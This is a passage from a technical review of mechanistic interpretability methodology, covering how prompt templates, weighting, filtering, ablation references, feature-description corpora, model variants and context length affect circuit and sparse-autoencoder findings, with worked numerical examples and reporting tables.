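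### One circuit per template, or none for the task?

The two template studies lead to different recommendations. Franco and colleagues take the circuit for a single prompt as their unit and describe clusters of these circuits. Wu and colleagues argue that, because nobody can go through all possible templates, a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, and we can't reliably predict what an intervention on a task circuit will do on an untested template.

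The number of possible templates is unlimited, but a model may use only a few circuits to handle them. In GPT-2 small, 15 wordings in two name orders produced only two clusters. Two circuits, with a rule for when each applies, would reasonably explain how the model does the task on those prompts. A new template could still fall outside both clusters, so authors need to say which templates they tested.

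The number of clusters also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand and scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B on each subtask. Sun measured the similarity between two subtasks as the rank correlation between their edge scores. With a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single cluster. With a cutoff of 0.6 there were about five clusters, and the number approached 64 as the cutoff approached 1. Someone who reports that a task has five circuits should also give the cutoff.

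Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This might suit research on how models divide up their work, but it makes the claim that a circuit covers its task true by definition. Readers would also have to extract another circuit to learn whether a finding applies to a new prompt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to tell which templates engage the same circuit.

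They also consider whether training could produce models with one circuit per task. Models with few nonzero weights tend to have smaller task circuits, perhaps because sparsity forces templates to share a circuit. In their experiments with sparse models of Python code, the circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased. But the overlap between the circuits for two different tasks grew to a similar extent, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes.

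Wu and colleagues ask researchers to test claims about task circuits on changed templates. Reporting results for each template would help under either recommendation, so we don't have to choose between them to describe the prompts properly.

### Why the weights matter

Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.0 on template A and 0.4 on template B. If half the prompts use each template, the average is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If there are nine A prompts for every B prompt, the average is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. Only the mix of prompts differs between the two cases.

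Templates with equal numbers of prompts don't always get equal weight. When researchers divide the circuit's average Q by the model's average Q, templates on which the model has a larger Q count for more. Suppose templates A and B have the same number of prompts, the model's Q is 1.0 on A and 0.25 on B, and the circuit's Q is 1.0 on A and 0.1 on B. The combined faithfulness is then 1.1 / 1.25 = 0.88.

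The weights can also change the circuit itself. To find a circuit for many prompts, Wu and colleagues average each edge's score over the prompts and keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. An edge that scores 0.6 on template A and −0.6 on template B averages zero at equal weights, so it would drop out even though it matters on both. If A has nine times the weight of B, the edge averages 0.48 and might stay in.

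Méloux and colleagues express the general point in a formula. If S(e, x, x′) is the effect of edge e on clean input x with comparison input x′, then circuit discovery tries to estimate

μ(e) = the average of S(e, x, x′) over pairs (x, x′) drawn from a distribution D.

The weights are part of D, so a paper that doesn't give them leaves open which quantity it has estimated.

The right way to weight templates depends on the purpose. Researchers often weight them equally, which is convenient but need not match how common the sentences are in real text. Makou and colleagues' mixed condition follows the word frequencies in the training data. Sun weights each subtask by its probability, so a model can count as stable even if its circuit changes on rare subtasks. That makes sense for measuring typical performance, but less so for studying unusual inputs. If researchers report the score for each template,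 readers can apply the weights that suit their question.

### What a filter does

Franco and colleagues traced only the prompts the model answered correctly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states that its indirect-object prompts are an equal mix of the two name orders, restricted to prompts on which the unmodified model performs perfectly.

Filtering prompts can unintentionally change how much each group counts toward the average. Pythia-70m, the smallest model in the frequency experiment, got 30.1% of the copying prompts right in the rarest of the four word-frequency bands and 67.0% in the most common. If we started with equal numbers from these two bands and kept only the prompts it got right, 31% of the remaining prompts would have rare words and 69% common ones. If faithfulness were, hypothetically, 0.4 on rare words and 1.0 on common ones, this filter would raise the average from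 0.70 to 0.81.

A filter may remove the prompts that have a different circuit. In Sun's addition experiment, problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number fell into different clusters. The model did better when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Keeping only correct answers would leave fewer problems with a longer second number, so a circuit averaged over the remaining examples would mostly reflect problems with a longer first number.

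### What to write down

These experiments suggest that a description of the prompts should include six items. The last column gives example entries for an invented study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

| Item | What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | the code and random seed, or the prompts themselves | script and seed in the repository, with a file of all 12,000 prompts |
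| Templates | the full text of each frame, its share of the prompts, and the result on it | 15 wordings in two name orders, 400 prompts for each combination; faithfulness from 0.58 to 0.97 |
| Slot vocabularies | every word list and the rule for choosing the words | 100 first names, 20 places and 20 objects, each a single token |
| Token frequency | the range for each list, and the corpus used to count | names between 2 and 90 per million tokens in The Pile |
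| Filter | the exact rule, and how many prompts it removed from each template | kept if the right name was the top prediction; 8,900 left, from 61% to 88% per template |
| Sample size | prompts for finding and for testing the circuit, number of draws, and overlap between them | five draws of 1,000 to find it, 2,000 others to test it; mean Jaccard index 0.58 |

Template texts alone may not identify the prompts. Wu and colleagues' table lists 15 agreement templates, but four pairs look identical in print. The templates in each pair presumably differ in the words that fill their slots, so the description should include the word lists too. Word frequency is easiest to report for models like Pythia, whose training corpus is public. For other models, researchers would have to count words in a substitute corpus and name it.

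The number of prompts is also weak evidence of how stable a circuit is. Makou and colleagues used 1,050 training prompts per draw, yet in their largest model only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three draws from a band. They recommend at least three extractions, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. This can take a lot of compute, since their 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time. Someone who can run only one extraction can still say so and avoid claims about individual edges.

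Publishing the prompts in a file would provide much of the information in the table with little effort, because readers could count the templates and words themselves. The file should include the prompts that the filter removed, along with the model's answers to them, so that readers can check whether the filter removed one kind of sentence more than another.

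## How does the choice of comparison inputs change the claim?

An experiment's result depends on the comparison inputs, or reference distribution, as well as the prompts, so even a complete file of prompts doesn't fully describe the experiment. In experiments on circuits, the comparison inputs supply the activations that replace a component's own. In work on features, they are the corpus that researchers search for the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and researchers base the feature's description on those texts.

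### What a replacement holds constant

When researchers replace an activation to remove a component's contribution, they call it an ablation. The common types differ in what they insert:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Noise ablation adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens and uses the activations that result.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a dataset.
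- Resample ablation inserts its activation on one other prompt. That prompt can be a random draw or a minimally changed version of the studied prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in".
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced, inserts the constant that minimizes the expected loss of the ablated model.

Suppose an attention head writes the value 3 on the studied prompts, 3 on prompts with the same template and other names, and 0 on unrelated text. Suppose also that this value is added directly to the logit of the correct name. Replacing 3 with another value r then lowers the logit by 3 − r.

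| Replacement | Inserted value r | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 3 |
| mean over unrelated text | 0 | 3 |
| mean over the same template with other names | 3 | 0 |
| one other prompt from the same template | 3 | 0 |

The head seems to do nothing with a same-template reference but has a large effect with a general-text reference. Both measurements are correct. The head writes 3 whatever the names are, so it doesn't help the model tell one name from another. But it responds to something that the template sentences share and unrelated text lacks, perhaps a cue that a name comes next. The same-template reference holds that cue constant, so the effect appears only when the general-text reference removes it.

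Zero and the general-text mean give the same result here only because the head writes 0 on unrelated text. If it wrote 2 there, the general-text mean would lower the logit by 1, and zero would still lower it by 3. Optimal ablation, like the same-template mean, would show that the head is unimportant. Inserting the constant 3 reproduces the original model exactly on the studied prompts, so the best constant must do at least as well.

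Miller and colleagues found a case where resample ablation and zero ablation disagree about whether a connection belongs in the circuit. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". The model uses one connection, from the input to an attention head, only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input doesn't change the output, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position information, so under that method the connection belongs in the circuit.

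An earlier evaluation tested three automated search methods on this model and a similar one. The methods used resample ablation or an approximation of it, but the answer key contained the connections that matter under zero ablation, and none of them fully recovered the circuit in that key. When Miller and colleagues switched to the key for resample ablation and had every method score individual connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

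The reference can also set the scale on which researchers score a circuit, as the comparison sentence does in the Q formula. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calculates faithfulness by subtracting the score of the model with every component ablated from the scores of both the circuit and the full model, then dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. In an invented example where the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3, faithfulness is 3 / 4 = 0.75 if the fully ablated model scores 0, and 1 / 2 = 0.50 if it scores 2. In a real experiment, changing the reference would also change the circuit's score.

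### Noise or another name

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of two ways to create the comparison input. One adds strong random noise to the key tokens. The other replaces those tokens with similar ones, so that the new prompt is also an ordinary sentence.

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" uses 145 pairs of prompts to look for the layers where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, recalls facts. When noise was added to the subject of the prompt, restoring the MLPs' original activations had a clearly larger effect around layer 16, which an earlier study had taken as a sign that the model retrieves facts there. When the subject was replaced with another one, this peak was barely noticeable. Across the settings tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.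 The paper doesn't conclude that noise always exaggerates the effect, because token replacement gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

On indirect object identification, token replacement and noise picked out different heads. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. On 500 clean prompts, the heads that copy the name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After token replacement, they behaved the same way with the two names swapped, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name recovered the full logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend token replacement where possible.

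The choice of which word to replace also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they missed most of the three main name-copying heads. When they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, almost every technique found all three. They suggest that the first change traces which name is correct or where it appears, while the second shows where the model processes the names themselves. Both comparison inputs come from the same template, so a paper that reports only "we patched from prompts with other names" omits a detail that affects which heads it finds.

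The choice of comparison inputs can also prevent a particular metric from detecting some components. When the comparison prompts use three unrelated names, as those of Wang and colleagues do, the probability of the original indirect object falls to 0.0005. Two heads in GPT-2 small push against the right name, but they can hardly lower a probability that is already near zero. Zhang and Nanda missed both heads when they measured probability, but could detect them with the logit difference.

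### The 87% figure under other references

Miller and colleagues (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Other reasonable procedures gave the same circuit scores above 100% or below 0% on the same task.

Only part of that spread comes from the reference. Scores rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, and fell when they ablated every token position. Faithfulness was systematically lower when they kept the same comparison prompts but switched from means to single resampled prompts. The drop was statistically significant for whole heads but not for connections.

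They also found that the score kept rising as they averaged over more comparison prompts. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. So even two studies that both "mean-ablate over prompts with three unrelated names" may get different scores if one averages over more prompts.

### What later studies add

These two papers, from 2023 and 2024, mostly tested small, older models. Méloux and colleagues later varied the reference for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct while keeping the prompts fixed, so resampling the prompts can't explain the differences. They used the same scoring method to extract circuits with three references: a mean pooled over token positions, a separate mean for each position, and the paired comparison prompt.

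For the greater-than task, the pooled-mean circuit had 28 edges, the position-mean circuit 33 and the paired-prompt circuit 16. The reported overlaps imply that all 16 edges of the paired-prompt circuit are also in the pooled-mean circuit, while the position-mean circuit shares only 14 edges with it. The position-mean circuit was also less accurate, and disagreed with the full model's output on 41% of inputs, compared with 19 or 20% for the other two. For subject–verb agreement, the choice of reference made little difference, since 24 of the paired-prompt circuit's 25 edges were also in the pooled-mean circuit.

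The results for indirect object identification are harder to interpret because all three circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. The position-mean circuit had six edges and shared only two with each of the others, but differences between circuits that match the model this poorly don't tell us much about it. Méloux and colleagues highlight an even lower overlap for the greater-than task, a Jaccard index of 0.086, but that comparison changes both the reference and the averaging rule. When only the reference changes, the index is 0.571.

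A separate test on GPT-2 small used noise to create the comparison input and varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5. The selected components changed with the noise strength, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. The paper recommends varying the comparison input and reporting how the circuit changes.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how a model picks up off-by-one addition, where the answer is always the ordinary sum plus one. When the researchers ablated the heads they thought were responsible, accuracy on the off-by-one task fell to 0%, and accuracy measured against the ordinary sums rose to 100%. The result was the same whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zero, with a mean over 100 ordinary addition problems, or with a value specific to each problem. This is good evidence that the heads are necessary, but because the accuracies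 were at 0% and 100%, the test could not have revealed smaller differences between the three replacements.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. It scores each method by how well it ranks backups above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.75 with mean ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.70 with noise. A method that ablates heads in combination scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. Backups do little until another head fails, so ablating single heads was probably the wrong test for them whatever the replacement. This suggests that some of the sensitivity to references comes from measurements that don't suit the question. However, the mean, the resampled values and the noise all came from the same 96 indirect-object prompts, so the test doesn't include general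 text as a reference, which made the difference in the three-value example.

In most of these comparisons, either the circuit or the test changes with the reference. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) fixes the set of heads first, then tests their effect under removal and under patching in both directions. This separates two easily confused questions, whether another reference would lead to a different circuit and whether it would change the measured effect of the same circuit.

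### Activations that no real input produces

A more basic objection to some of these experiments is that if a replacement puts the model in a state no real input could produce, the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works.

Means can have this problem even when they come from real prompts. If a head writes 0 on half the reference prompts and 6 on the other half, its mean is 3, a value it never writes. Patching individual numbers within an activation can also cause the problem. Suppose natural activations have two coordinates and always lie within a distance of 5 from the origin. The points (4, 1) and (1, 4) are both natural, at about 4.1 from the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (4, 1) and the second from (1, 4) gives (4, 4), which is about 5.7 from the origin and so outside the natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on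 neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple geometric setting like this one, enough swaps are bound to produce such points, and reports that they are common in practice across several types of intervention.

A similar mismatch can occur between whole components. When researchers freeze everything outside a circuit at its values from another prompt, the model really produced each value, but the combination may be new. Using ordinary sentences as comparison inputs, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, makes the individual activations realistic but doesn't guarantee that they would occur together.

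An unnatural activation may be harmless if it differs from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score chatbot responses, includes a test meant to separate harmless cases from harmful ones. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of the clean ones, adjusting for the clean activations' spread and correlations. By default, it flags distances above 2. It then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in scores, and pernicious otherwise.

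Checks like this are useful, but the default cutoff seems too low. If activations vary in 64 dimensions and follow the bell-shaped distribution that the library assumes, a typical clean activation has a distance of about √64 = 8. Unless the distance is rescaled first, a cutoff of 2 would flag nearly everything. The second step is also doubtful, since we would expect a component that matters to have a large effect. The check itself also depends on which clean inputs someone chooses to define a normal activation.

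Researchers also disagree about when such effects are misleading. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that patching a chosen direction within a component can change the output by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, which they called an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the experiments were trained and evaluated.

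While this question remains unsettled, a claim can at least specify which interventions it covers by stating which values may replace a component's original value. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives two examples. If researchers claim that a neuron is above some value x exactly when a token is a variable that holds a string, then changing the neuron to any other value above x that occurs in ordinary use should not affect performance. If they claim that a component is irrelevant, they should be able to replace its value with any value it takes on the pretraining data.

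The second test is stricter than mean ablation because the circuit must work when the rest of the model takes many different values, not just their average. The researchers found this test much harder to pass in early experiments and used mean ablation in their paper, though they argue that the loss in faithfulness is not severe. A circuit that passes only with mean ablation supports the weaker claim that the rest of the model can be held at its average.

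### The corpus behind a feature's description

Researchers usually describe a feature by having a person or another language model look for what the texts that activate it have in common, without replacing anything. The description therefore depends on what the corpus contains.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that what a neuron appears to represent can depend on which texts are searched. One example is neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, it responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each corpus gave a clear pattern, but none of the patterns carried over to the others.

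The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary combinations of neurons), and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The comparison with random sentences alone would suggest that neurons have meanings, but random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did. A clear pattern among a direction's top sentences is therefore no evidence that this direction in particular has a meaning in the model.

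"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. This average probably rests on few neurons, since the paper's table lists 25 sets for neurons over all four corpora together. The paper attributes the differences between corpora mainly to the layout of BERT's activations. Sentences from each corpus occupy a separate region, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences from one corpus that lie furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and resemble one another, but a different corpus has different extreme sentences. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

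Some directions had a more general meaning. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a token becomes steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rises. This was true of 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs in any single corpus, but only 1.9% in all four. That is more than we would expect by chance, but most of the relationships visible in one corpus did not hold in all of them.

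Sparse autoencoder features should in principle do better, since their training favors directions that are active on few inputs, but the corpus still matters. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tests how the steps of automatic description affect feature scores. In its tests, the choice of corpus determined which features could be scored at all, which the paper calls a small selection bias. Average scores from different corpora may therefore cover different features, which makes them hard to compare. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that the choice of examples can also influence a score. Some researchers use only the strongest activations, while others sample from the whole range.

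A feature may also match its description on one corpus but miss the concept on another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. They tested these features on several datasets, including some they built, and found that the features transferred inconsistently between them.

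*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines why classifiers that use a few features each do poorly when the inputs change. The researchers used automatic descriptions to remove features that seemed irrelevant to the task. On two datasets, this raised the AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, by 0.024 and 0.052. But they concluded that irrelevant features were not the main cause, and then considered whether the features themselves fail to generalize.

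The autoencoder's training data also limits the claim. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a case study on a small Qwen chat model, autoencoders trained on web text failed to express the model's refusal direction, which is linked to declining requests, as a combination of a few features. An autoencoder trained on chat data did better. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that training on data unfamiliar to the model produces features that vary more with the random seed and hold up less well across datasets. A failure to find a refusal feature may therefore result from the autoencoder's training data.

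Bolukbasi and colleagues propose testing descriptions on several datasets. The description "song titles", for example, should also predict which sentences in novels activate the feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such a test can reject a description that fits only one corpus but can't show whether the model uses the direction. To show that, researchers have to intervene, and then they also need a reference in the first role.

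### What to report for each role

The minimum is similar for both roles, although the details differ.

| | For replacement activations | For feature descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Source | zero, the noise strength, or the exact comparison prompts | the corpus searched for examples, and the corpus that trained the autoencoder |
| Amount | number of prompts averaged, and any overlap with the test prompts | number of tokens searched, and share of features with too few examples to describe |
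| Selection | means per template and position, or pooled; for paired prompts, which words differ | number of texts inspected, and whether they are the strongest or from the whole range |
| Second reference | the effect with a reference that holds something else constant | how well the description predicts activations on another corpus |
| Limits | which replacements the claim allows, and how far the patched activations are from natural ones | the kinds of text and the activation levels on which nobody checked the description |

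Some papers already report much of this. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) computes its means separately at each token position, over a large set of number pairs not used in the evaluation, and lists the parts of the model it leaves unmodified. Repeating experiments with a second reference value takes more work, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reruns its main experiments with a mean over comparison inputs because the zero it used first is an arbitrary value for the model.

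The claim about the head in the three-value example could include two comparisons: "On these template sentences, the head raises the logit of the right name by 3 compared with unrelated text, and by 0 compared with the same sentences with other names." A reader can then see that the head responds to the type of sentence, not to the particular names.

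## Which model and what length of input does a finding cover?

A measurement comes from one set of weights run on inputs of a certain length, but papers often present the finding as a fact about "GPT-2" or about language models in general. Most of the circuit studies discussed so far used prompts of one or two sentences, while the models accept inputs of a thousand tokens or many more.

### What can carry over to another model

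Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data. Two models trained from different random seeds are therefore different instances, even if everything else is the same. The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so we have no reason to expect the third head of a layer to do the same job in both. Trott lists five ways in which a mechanism could still correspond across models:

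- **Functional:** components in both models do the same thing, wherever they are.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in a similar place in the network, such as layer 3 or halfway through the layers.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way, for example by using the output of a certain kind of head.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to a similar geometric structure in the weights or activations.

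A claim can hold on one of these axes and fail on another. "Other models have name-copying heads too" is a functional claim, and it could be true even if the heads are in early layers of one model and late layers of another. Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as additional evidence.

Trott tested two of the axes on 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The experiment covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 training checkpoints. Trott measured each head's average attention from a token to the one before it in ten English stories. Strong 1-back attention emerged around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variance in maximum 1-back attention. The heads'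 location was less consistent, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

The agreement in timing is somewhat coarse, because Pythia's early checkpoints double in step number (256, 512, then 1,000). The experiment also measured only where heads attend, and Trott acknowledges that it didn't test whether the models' predictions depend on those heads. The experiment supports a claim about when an attention pattern appears in Pythia models, but not yet a claim about a shared function.

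### The same algorithm with different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) extracted circuits for four simple tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spanning 300 billion training tokens. Some attention heads changed roles while performance on the tasks hardly changed. In Pythia-160M, head (4,6) began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, which makes "Friday" more likely after "Thursday", lost that role late in training just as another head took it up.

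To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps. At each checkpoint they identified the relevant heads afresh by their behaviour, then calculated for each step:

share = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating every component that could feed this step

The shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The result was similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so the claim "this model finds the indirect object in these three steps" stayed true for much longer than the claim "head (4,6) copies the name".

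With a share of 50%, other routes may still contribute, and the details varied between models. Pythia-160M did the task without the heads that detect duplicated names, which the larger models used. Two heads in GPT-2 small suppress the right name, while their counterparts in Pythia help by suppressing the wrong one. The description "these heads suppress names that are already strongly predicted" therefore fits both models, but "these heads hurt performance" fits only GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues studied one model family and warn that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may show different trends.

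In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a circuit in a small model can predict one in a larger model. They scored the importance of 528 heads and MLPs in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, then trained a matrix to convert these into scores for the 700 heads and MLPs of the 3-billion-parameter model. When they trained the matrix on five tasks and tested it on a sixth, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44 on a measure that combines faithfulness across circuit sizes. Circuits found directly in the larger model averaged 0.38, and a random matrix gave 0.25.

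This may be weaker evidence of shared mechanisms than it looks, because the matrix is fitted to the larger model during training, so part of its success may not come from the smaller model's circuit. A control with scrambled scores from the smaller model helps show how much that circuit contributes. For indirect object identification, the scrambled scores reached 0.28 and the real ones 0.31, so the circuit added little. For multiple-choice questions, the figures were 0.27 and 0.48. Shao and colleagues also report that prediction got worse when the two models differed more in size and was much weaker in Qwen-2.5.

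High faithfulness in several models isn't enough to show that they share an algorithm. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, ran the same search on two tasks in six models. All 12 circuits scored at least 0.91 under patching, but scores varied much more under zero ablation, where the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-1.4B fell from 0.91 to 0.54. *CircuitKIT* also reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three search seeds, but these measure how repeatable the method is on one set of weights. A paper that reports "three seeds" needs to say whether it trained three models or searched one model three times.

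### Circuits after fine-tuning

Most people use models that developers have trained further after initial training on text. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit still works after this further training. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with "Box F contains the". The researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B and ran the same heads, without adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions.

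| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had almost no accuracy, so the 72 heads still matter. But when Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The claim that these heads account for most of the performance therefore carries over to all three fine-tuned models, but the claim that the circuit has 72 heads doesn't. The groups of heads also kept their roles of finding the position of the right box and passing it on.

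The study covers one base model and one task in which nothing moves between boxes. Its example prompts are unfinished sentences, whereas Vicuna normally receives a user's message in a chat. The score of 0.97 therefore shows that the circuit is still present in Vicuna's weights, but not that Vicuna uses it in conversation.

### Autoencoders moved from base to chat models

Researchers have often trained a sparse autoencoder on a base model and then used it on the chat version. One way to test this is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the loss rose by 0.863 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 in the chat version, but the test text came from web pages, not chats. *Gemma Scope* (2024) tested its autoencoders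 on 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Those trained on the base model increased the loss only slightly more than those trained on the chat model.

Whether a finding carries over from one model to another can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared autoencoders for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that generates text by filling in masked words. The base autoencoders transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest.

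All of these are averages over many tokens, so an autoencoder could miss a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 with almost no effect on the average loss. In the earlier example, autoencoders trained on web text missed a chat model's refusal direction. Good reconstruction supports using a base autoencoder on a chat model in general, but a claim about a particular feature needs a test of that feature in the chat model.

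Newer suites differ in whether they use base or instruction-tuned models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trains autoencoders on the base Gemma 3 models, then fine-tunes the autoencoders on responses from the chat versions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers six base models and one instruction-tuned model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on the grounds that these are closer to what people deploy. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the autoencoder comes from the GPT-4o base model, while the conversations come from later versions of it. The paper states both sources, which readers need to know to understand what the features describe.

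### Precision, tokenizer and chat template

The same checkpoint can be run at different numerical precisions. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers between 256 and 512 in steps of 2, so an activation of 300.7 becomes 300, and a difference of 0.5 between two prompts' activations can disappear. The steps are much smaller for small activations, so rounding probably matters most for components with very large values and for features close to the threshold at which they become active.

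The tokenizer affects which prompts are comparable across models. A name that is one token in GPT-2 may be two in another model, which shifts every later word by one position. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by using only names that are single tokens in every model, but this leaves other names untested.

A chat template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking, and often puts a system prompt with general instructions in front. The template changes where the answer appears. After the bare prompt "John gave a drink to", the model predicts the name at the word "to". In a chat, the model's reply follows a marker that opens its turn, and may begin with "The answer is" or repeat the sentence before giving the name. An experimenter can put the unfinished sentence into the model's turn so that the name comes next again, but attention heads can still attend to the markers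 and any system prompt. A finding from bare text shouldn't be worded as a finding about chats unless someone has tested it with the template.

### Three different lengths

"Context length" can mean the model's maximum length, the length of the studied prompts (including any system prompt), or the position of the token where the experimenter takes the measurement. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in GPT-2 small, the maximum is 1,024 tokens, the prompt is 14 tokens long, and the measurement is at the last token, position 14.

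A model's maximum input length can depend on how the model is run. Qwen3-4B was trained on inputs of up to 32K (32,768) tokens. *SpotAttention* (2026), a study of faster attention methods, treats this as the limit and leaves out a benchmark that starts at 64K. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) runs the same model with YaRN, which rescales its position encoding so it can read longer inputs. The weights are identical, but the model computes attention differently, so a finding from one setting needs checking in the other.

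The position of the measured token matters because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a prompt has 2,000 tokens but the experimenter measures at position 10, the 1,990 tokens after it have no influence on the result. A long prompt tests a mechanism at long range only if the experimenter measures late in the prompt and the relevant words are far apart.

### How a longer input can change a mechanism

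Position encodings give the model its information about word order. GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so tests at positions 1 to 20 never use the vector for position 900. Pythia, Llama and Qwen use rotary encodings, which make the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Moving a whole sentence to a later position doesn't change the distances between its tokens, but inserting a paragraph between two mentions of "John" increases the distance between them.

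More text also means more competition for attention. The attention that a head pays to all tokens adds up to 1. Suppose a head gives the right name a score of s and every other token a score of 0. With n tokens, the attention on the name is

a = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

If s is 5, the name gets 0.91 of the attention among 15 tokens, 0.13 among 1,024 and less than 0.01 among 32,768. A head that copies the name reliably in a short sentence could contribute almost nothing in a long document. Some models also limit certain layers to a window of recent tokens, and heads in those layers can't attend to a name outside the window.

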